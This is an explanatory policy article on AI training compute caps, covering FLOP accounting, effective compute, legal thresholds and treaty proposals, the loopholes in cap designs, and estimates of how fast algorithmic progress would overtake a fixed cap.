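# Limiting AI Training Compute While Leaving Algorithmic Research Unrestricted

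## What a training compute cap limits and what it leaves free

A training compute cap is a binding limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, or on the hardware that supplies it. People who want to slow the development of advanced AI have proposed such caps because, for more than a decade, the most capable models have tended to be the ones trained with the most computation. Some proposals also restrict research into better training methods. Under a cap without that restriction, researchers can still look for ways to get more out of the same chips, and the methods they find make the next model trained at the limit more capable than the last one.

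### Training and how to count it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as half a sentence into an output such as the next word. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such arithmetic step is a floating-point operation. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the FLOP of a training run to the distance a car has travelled. "Compute" is the everyday word for that total and, loosely, for the hardware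 too.

AI models are trained on specialised chips, most of them descended from graphics processors, and the Nvidia H100 is a common unit for counting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 16 H100s need about a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP. That implies roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, about the H100's full rated speed, so a real run would take longer. At the same speed, 16,000 H100s would take a week to perform 10^25 FLOP and ten weeks to perform 10^26. That many chips must exchange data constantly over fast links, so developers usually install them together in clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) mentions an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would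 draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Developers pay for more training compute because it produces better models. As they increase compute, network size and the amount of data together, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Performance on practical tasks, such as passing an exam or solving a mathematics problem, improves less smoothly and sometimes in jumps. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers covered the difference by spending more and buying more chips.

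A training cap does not limit the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need roughly 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. A limit on hardware has the most force during training because that is when a developer cannot do without a large installation.

### What researchers stay free to improve

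In this debate, "algorithms" means nearly everything about training except the chips. The best-known part is architecture, the internal layout of the network. The Transformer is the 2017 design behind today's language models, and Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as people already had. A later example is the "mixture of experts", which the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, cites as a recent gain in efficiency. This design sends each input through only part of the network and skips the computation for the rest.

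Other researchers work on optimisers, the rules for how far and in which direction to shift each weight. Others work on data, including which text to use, how to clean it and how to generate more. This work includes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can get powerful capabilities with a fraction of the FLOP. Some gains come mostly from dividing compute better. The "Chinchilla" rule, from 2022, is a guide to splitting a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more data, and following it made models better without using more compute.

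Post-training is the work done on a model after pre-training, its long first pass through general text. It includes fine-tuning on particular tasks, reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and practice at using tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes these steps as using far less compute than pre-training. This is a problem for a cap because a small amount of extra compute, used well, can add a good deal of capability.

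### Effective compute

To put chips and ideas on one scale, researchers multiply them:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a training method gets from a given amount of compute, relative to the methods of a base year in which A = 1. E is effective compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model in the base year with 10^25 FLOP. Researchers then find methods that reach the same test scores with a third of the compute, so A = 3. The developer can now rebuild the old model with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Or it can use the full 10^25 FLOP again and get a model as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and so three times as many chips, in the base year.

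In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated how much effective compute grew for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute had grown about 300,000-fold and efficiency, by their measure, 25-fold, which they multiplied to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They considered the 25-fold estimate conservative and were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain that if each year's discoveries halve the compute needed for a fixed performance, effective compute doubles every year.

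*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists ways the formula oversimplifies. One is that an innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a small network and a factor of ten for a large one, so no single value of A fits both. Another is that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at producing new ones, and E does not distinguish between the two.

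The first fault looks serious, because A depends partly on C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reconstructs a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over an older type of network. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from changes that yield larger gains as the training run gets bigger, chiefly the switch to the Transformer and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule. A developer working under a low cap may therefore not get the efficiency that a large laboratory measures on its own runs. The formula is still good enough to show what a cap holds fixed and what it doesn't.

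### Why policymakers reach for the chips

If capability depends on A and C together, a government could in principle try to limit either. Nearly all the practical interest has been in limiting C, and the standard explanation comes from Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They name four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in a building with an industrial power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia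 had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Barnett, writing in August 2026, still calls the chain "extremely concentrated".

A regulator can also act before the model exists, because a developer knows in advance roughly how many FLOP a training run will take.

Sastry and colleagues apply the same four tests to algorithms and rate them low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. A training method may fit in a few pages, and taking a paper off a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues cite the case of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Secrecy inside companies does slow the spread of ideas, and the authors expected the leading laboratories to publish less than they used to. But thieves can copy files, employees can take what they know to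 new jobs, and a second team working on the same problem can discover the same method independently.

Hardware is still hard to police. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an inspector who found the building wouldn't know from that alone what the chips were doing.

### Thresholds and caps

The FLOP figures that several governments have written into law are thresholds rather than caps. A developer that exceeds one has extra duties but may continue training.

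The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as having "systemic risk" (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk). The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will (*Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya). California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, applies above 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Its duties include publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, and it sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Neither law sets a compute limit above which training is illegal.

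The tenfold difference between the two thresholds mostly determines which companies have to do the paperwork. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) guessed that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the lower European threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected.

Better algorithms also make thresholds less effective over time, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act has the Commission amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Lowering a threshold brings more developers under the same duties. An industry that has already bought its chips would find a lower cap much harder to accept, because it would outlaw training runs that were legal the year before.

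As of late November 2026, no government appears to have adopted a true cap on training compute. The closest measure in force is an American export rule that took effect on 19 November, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The cutoff is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule limits certain customers' access to hardware but does not cap the size of a training run. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. An earlier American regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025,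 would have limited how many chips a middle tier of countries could import without special licences. The government never enforced it, and the November rule rescinds it.

Voluntary limits have got no further. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 does not legally compel them to change course (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross. He did not say what level the limits should be, but suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Better algorithms improve perplexity, as do more chips, so this would limit something closer to E than to C.

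### A fixed C and a growing A

The policy in question has two halves. Nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, C*. Everybody may invent, test, publish and use better algorithms, provided that no training run goes over C*. The most effective compute that anyone can lawfully put into a model at time t is then

E_max(t) = A(t) × C*

and the law holds only the second factor still.

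A cap C* of 10^25 FLOP prohibits a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the tenth year just as it does in the first. But a cap is meant to keep models below some level of capability, and it can fail to do that even if everyone complies. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with base-year methods (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). The cap keeps that model out of reach as long as A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year, stays below 100. Four successive threefold improvements bring A to 81, and a fifth brings it to 243, at which point the model can be trained under the cap.

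Barnett adds that as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, people who don't comply could train one on small clusters that no inspector watches, or, in the extreme case, on a single consumer graphics card. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted includes such restrictions.

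That conclusion depends on how fast A grows once a cap is in place. Barnett reports published estimates of its past growth that already range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and they come from a period when compute was also growing rapidly. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so they can test fewer ideas if a cap reduces the supply of chips. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers some evidence that only very tight limits would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

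## What a cap counts and where it is set

How much a cap slows research depends on what it counts. If a government forbids any single training run above 10^24 FLOP, a company can still do a thousand smaller ones to look for better methods. A limit on how many chips the company may own would instead make its experiments compete with the final training run for hardware. Most proposals limit one of five quantities: the FLOP in a training run, the size of a cluster, a country's stock of chips, the output of chip factories, or the share of a company's compute that goes into research.

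### FLOP per training run

The simplest rule bans training runs above a fixed number of operations. It applies to the step that produces a more capable model and leaves other work on the same chips alone, so a bank can keep running its fraud detector and a chemist can keep simulating molecules. The rule barely restricts experiments. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory could perform 1,000 test runs of 10^23 FLOP each, or 10^26 FLOP in all. But it could not test any idea at 10^25 FLOP, so it would not see the full benefit of a scale-dependent innovation, an algorithmic improvement that helps greatly in large training runs but little in small ones.

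*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, sorts training runs into three tiers. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval, and officials from a coalition led by the United States and China monitor them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP require no permission. The coalition could later change these thresholds, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses that need further study.

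They set the limit this low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. They also expected algorithms and data to keep improving before any treaty took effect, so a model trained at the limit would by then be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than one trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025. And they want to stop before AI systems can do AI research themselves, because such systems could find algorithms that make up for the limit on compute. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police inference as well as training.

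The limit looked less drastic in 2025 than it does now. Scher and colleagues pointed out that many near-frontier models were only slightly above it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. The draft lets people go on using existing models, but every new model would have to be trained with no more than about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading ones.

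Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a much higher hard limit of 10^27 FLOP for training and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running a finished system. At current scales, the training limit would block the next generation of models but allow the present one. A treaty could also ban AI development above a threshold left for the signatories to agree on.

A cap can also rise on a schedule. Cleo Nardo's essay *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) suggests letting the training compute of the largest models grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the ceiling would rise by a factor of about 1.58 each year and double roughly every 18 months. A ceiling that began at 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^27 after five years, whereas the six-month doubling that Sastry and colleagues reported would produce the same tenfold increase in 20 months.

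Companies would probably accept a rising cap more readily than a fixed one, because they could still build a bigger model each year. But a rising cap would also restrict growth less. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the low end of published estimates, effective compute under the 0.2 target would grow almost fivefold a year (1.58 × 3). Without a cap, and with physical compute quadrupling every year, it would grow twelvefold.

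### Cluster size

A government can instead limit how many chips anyone may gather in one place without supervision. The MIRI draft sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents, meaning hardware with the combined computing power of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check what they were doing.

A cluster limit restricts the speed of training, and only indirectly its total size, since a patient owner can let a small cluster run for a long time. How long depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a real training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so 50% is a reasonable assumption. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and with 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, the sum is:

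16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year

An unmonitored cluster would therefore need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Few developers would start a run that long, because better chips or methods would overtake it before it finished.

The hardware limit matches the lower tier much less closely. The same 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval, in about two weeks, or about one week at their full rated speed. Over a year they could perform 25 times that amount. The treaty would make an unapproved run of that size illegal, but the hardware limit would not prevent it, and no inspector would be present.

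The four-year figure also depends on the number format. Chips perform more operations per second when each number uses fewer bits, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used for the 10^15 figure. A developer who could train entirely in 8 bits would need two years. A rule that counts FLOP should specify the precision, or developers will choose the definition that suits them.

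Owners can also pool their chips. Four owners with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year if they could train one model together over the internet. The rule therefore needs to define "one cluster", which the United States attempted in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order only required cloud companies to report clusters they hosted above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The networking condition covered chips that could work together on one training run and excluded loosely connected ones. The speed condition corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the MIRI limit. A January 2025 order revoked Executive Order 14110.

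Where a limit on cluster size constrains researchers, it restricts experiments more than a limit on each run does, because all runs share the same chips. A researcher with 16 chips has 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year for all work, including failed experiments. But a company with many small sites would escape the limit unless the rule counted all of its sites together.

The table also converts the various FLOP figures to a physical scale, using the same assumptions of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation.

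| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in a year | What happens at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1, which finishes in under eight months | Scher and colleagues would require approval |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 63 | Scher and colleagues would ban training |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 630 | EU duties begin |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 6,300 | Californian duties begin |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 63,000 | Aguirre would ban training |

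### A country's chips and the factories' output

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set hardware caps for whole countries, but the government never enforced it and later rescinded it. The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", the chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. This removes the ambiguity about precision, because a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gets the same score. The rule allotted most countries in its middle tier 790 million of these units for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allotment came to about 50,000 H100s per country. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer, did not count toward the allotment, and data-centre operators with special approval could exceed it.

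Fifty thousand H100s running for a year at 50% utilisation perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A country at its limit could therefore have come close to training a model on the scale of today's leaders, but only if it used every chip for that one run. A stock limit makes people choose between a large training run, experiments and serving users, so it is among the hardware limits more likely to slow algorithmic research, even though it doesn't forbid that research.

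A limit on a country's stock of chips also affects uses that nobody wants to restrict. A hospital network and a frontier laboratory draw on the same national allotment, and the laboratory can probably pay more. The limit also doesn't prevent any particular training run. People can avoid it by renting chips abroad, as acknowledged in the American rule of November 2026 on remote access. Ansari notes that export controls also depend on detecting chips that reach a buyer through a third country, and on stopping buyers from combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide no way to do either.

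Limiting chip production would affect every country at once. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a government could in principle restrict output at the factory, leaving fewer chips for every later use, including experiments. But a production limit doesn't remove the chips already sold. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and governments hold production to 1 million a year (both figures are invented). Total compute would still grow by up to 10% in the first year, and it would start to shrink only when old chips failed faster than factories replaced them.

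Scher and colleagues reject a plan that would track only new chips. They concede that new production may soon far exceed the existing stock, but argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the total. Their draft agreement has governments locate existing chips and track new ones while chip factories keep operating. They admit that a country could then break the agreement quickly. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime.

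### A share of each company's compute

The limits so far are absolute, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed a relative one for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. The government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute for inference for outside customers and, eventually, at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. About 5% would remain for improving capabilities, which would have to cover training new models, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

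This is the only one of the five approaches that directly targets experiment compute, meaning compute for testing research ideas. It also lets companies keep earning money from their existing models. Setting the inference floor at 100% would amount to a pause, because companies could not lawfully train anything.

The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Much of the work is both, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. If a company has to publish its code and results, it alone funds any capability research it slips into the safety budget, while its competitors share the benefit. But having to publish everything will make companies reluctant to use their best private methods in safety experiments, and they may then learn little from the results about their real models. AI Futures Project would allow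 some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It would also start the safety floor at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% only if the arrangement worked.

The published safety work would still advance capabilities somewhat. In its modelling, the group assumes this work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective research share is closer to 10%.

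A company could get around the inference floor by selling inference to a friendly outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. It could also save its customers' conversations and train on them. The proposal would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or logs. It relies on outside auditors with the same access as a privileged employee, and on interviewing and protecting whistleblowers. Even under a 100% floor, companies might stockpile data before the rule took effect, and their human engineers could still make inference cheaper.

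The compute allowed under a percentage limit also grows with the company. A company that owns a million H100-equivalents can use 50,000 of them for capability research under the 5% remainder, enough for about 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If it doubles its fleet, it doubles its research compute without breaking any rule. The floors slow a company down compared with what it would otherwise have done, but they set no ceiling on any model. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risk is higher and AI systems are more useful for safety research, so it wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the floors as it goes.

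### Which computation counts as training

Any rule about training has to define where training ends. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists four techniques that can preserve or raise a model's capability while using less training compute: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and spending more compute on inference. The paper is about thresholds, where a developer who stays under the line avoids some reporting. Under a cap, a developer who used these techniques to stay under the limit would have a model that the rule was supposed to prevent.

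Whether a developer complies with a cap can depend on how the rule counts fine-tuning. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer spends 9 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10^23 on later stages. If the rule counts each stage separately, both are legal. If it adds them up, as California does for its threshold, the total is 1.2 × 10^24 and the developer has broken the law. Adding them up is the better rule for a new model.

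A compute cap works badly for models trained before it existed. A model that took 10^27 FLOP to train is already far over the limit, so under a cumulative count nobody could ever alter it, even to fix a security flaw. If only new compute counts, anyone with access to the model's weights may add another 10^24 FLOP. Legislators could set a separate, lower limit for additions to old models, but they would have as little evidence for that number as for the main limit.

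Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Producing the attempts is the same operation as answering a customer, and it can take up much of the compute. A rule that counted only the weight adjustments would miss that compute. AI Futures Project worries about a loophole in which another company produces the attempts and sends them back, so that none of that compute is counted as the developer's.

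Distillation is harder still, because much of the new "student" model's ability comes from the compute used to train an existing "teacher". If the rule adds the teacher's compute to the student's, almost any student of a current frontier model would exceed the cap. If it doesn't, capabilities developed before the cap can pass into new models that use far less compute than the cap allows. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's owner to cooperate. One reason AI Futures Project gives for slowing American companies is that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to distil from.

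Ansari finds that the EU, American and British arrangements all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None gives regulators an independent technical way to check whether a developer stayed under a threshold by distilling, fine-tuning, or splitting one training run across several locations.

A cap on training alone leaves inference compute unrestricted, which is its widest gap. OpenAI's o-series models, which began in 2024, do better on hard problems when they spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. Scher and colleagues see them as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on very large training runs, a shift that would weaken the agreement they propose. Limits on chip stocks or production also restrict inference, since it uses the same hardware. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference directly, but that rate equals about 100,000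 H100s at full speed. A single copy of a model needs only a few chips, so the limit would restrict very large systems but not ordinary use.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

An American argument in late 2026 showed how much the choice of number can matter, even when the number only triggers duties. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which asks governments to require safety testing, public reporting and outside evaluation from large AI developers. The requirements would cover a developer only if it develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats both the compute and the financial conditions.

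In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 17 October in an X post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, where he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

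Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay that day urging Congress to pass safety legislation, including a power to halt the development of dangerous models. According to EconoTimes, Sacks said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. Rules meant for the frontier would impose costs on smaller developers that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

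On compute alone, Sacks has a point. About 630 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and at the 2025 price they would cost around $20 million, which a well-funded startup can raise. But a startup of that size would not meet the framework's money test, so the framework would not cover it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes the framework as applying only to the largest developers. If the bill keeps both tests, Sacks's warning holds only for companies that have grown very large by measures other than compute.

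Anthropic does not appear to have answered him on the compute line. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied publicly to critics of the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his statement at length. Cimino named four main criticisms, which concerned overriding state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that would trigger action, and whether the draft took account of the summer's security incidents.

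Sacks's complaint implies that the threshold should rise as frontier models get bigger. Others have concluded the same about the European threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. The Anthropic framework notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may instead fall over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make more sense. A reporting threshold can rise with the size of frontier models, though some capable models would then go unexamined. A cap that rose in the same way would permit larger training runs just as better algorithms were making the old limit less safe.

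## How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement falls to a third each year, progress is threefold a year. Published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might hold back a given capability for more than five years at the low end of that range and about eighteen months at the high end.

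### The main estimates

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new designs and compare them. Hernandez and Brown did this with 15 published image classifiers and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute than a new one but might need an impractical amount to reach a hard one, so the apparent contribution of algorithms can range from very little to nearly all of the progress.

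Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated progress statistically instead of retraining models. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard bodies of text. They started from a scaling law in which one part of the error shrinks as the network grows and another shrinks as the training text grows. They then assumed that a given network size and a given amount of text each count for a fixed percentage more every year, and fitted those percentages to the results. Training compute is roughly proportional to network size times the amount of text, so the sum of the two growth rates is the growth rate of compute efficiency. In their preferred model, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows about 2.7-fold a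 year, which people usually round to three.

Developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so a statistical fit can't easily separate their effects. The fit also assumes that all developers in a given year are equally skilled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, calls that assumption "clearly false". It reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. It also gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, recalculated on updated data.

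A newer estimate uses benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. Any one benchmark is useful only for a year or two before the best models score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 of them into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that a model's capability score follows

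score = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much the score gains from more compute, and b is the quality of everything else. To find k, they needed models that shared a training recipe and differed only in size. They had three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of

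e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Nearly everything here depends on k, and therefore on the 12 models used to estimate it. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It scores models released between 2023 and 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score levels, it tracks the smallest training run so far to reach that level and fits a line to those records. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement of which lines are most reliable.

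The individual lines vary widely, with one falling twofold a year and another 30,000-fold. The steeper line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less, and a week of research is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Still, when the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. A separate comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, or roughly a 40-fold reduction a year. The author's overall guess, in the full version of the post, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

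### Catching up and moving ahead

Most of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold probably comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating how an old design would have performed if trained with a modern compute budget.

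Catching up with an existing model is usually easier than building the first one, because a developer can distil the existing model or use it to generate training data, and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does not by itself let anyone go beyond the best model available to copy. For roughly this reason, the sixfold estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, although developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

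The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while benchmark scores include some of the gains from post-training, which has become much more important since 2023. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers sometimes tune their models to popular tests and recent models may score well by using more compute on each answer, which training FLOP doesn't include.

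There is some agreement on the lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 estimate alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of running open models. Epoch AI's overview estimates about tenfold a year when it includes post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though its author admits that his answer might change from day to day.

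The relevant rate of progress depends on whether the dangerous capability exists yet. If no model has it, developers have no model to distil it from, and the lower, frontier figures are the better guide. If a model trained before the cap already has it, and people can still query that model or download its weights, the higher catch-up figures apply. A cap introduced before any model has the capability therefore faces slower progress.

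### How long until the cap is overtaken

Let D be the compute needed today to train a model with some dangerous capability, K the cap (the C* of the earlier formula) and g the yearly efficiency gain. After t years the requirement has fallen to D / g^t. Developers can train the model lawfully once that figure reaches K:

D / g^t = K

g^t = D / K

t = ln(D/K) / ln(g)

If D is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and K is 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, then D/K is 500 and its natural logarithm is about 6.2. Dividing by ln(3), about 1.1, gives 5.7 years.

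D is hypothetical. It is about half the compute of the leading models of late 2026, so someone who thinks those models are still safe would want a larger D. The last column of the table uses 10^28, about ten times the compute of those models.

| Yearly gain g | Source of the figure | Years until overtaken, D = 5 × 10^26 | Years until overtaken, D = 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
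| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of D, even a large error in D changes it by a limited amount. If the dangerous model needs a tenth of the compute that everyone assumed, the cap fails 2.1 years sooner at threefold progress and about 7 months sooner at sixtyfold. Setting the cap ten times higher shortens the delay by the same amount. An error in g matters more, since sixtyfold progress uses up any margin 3.7 times as fast as threefold progress, whatever D and K are. If K is already above D, the cap causes no delay. For example, Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would not stop a model that needs 5 × 10^26.

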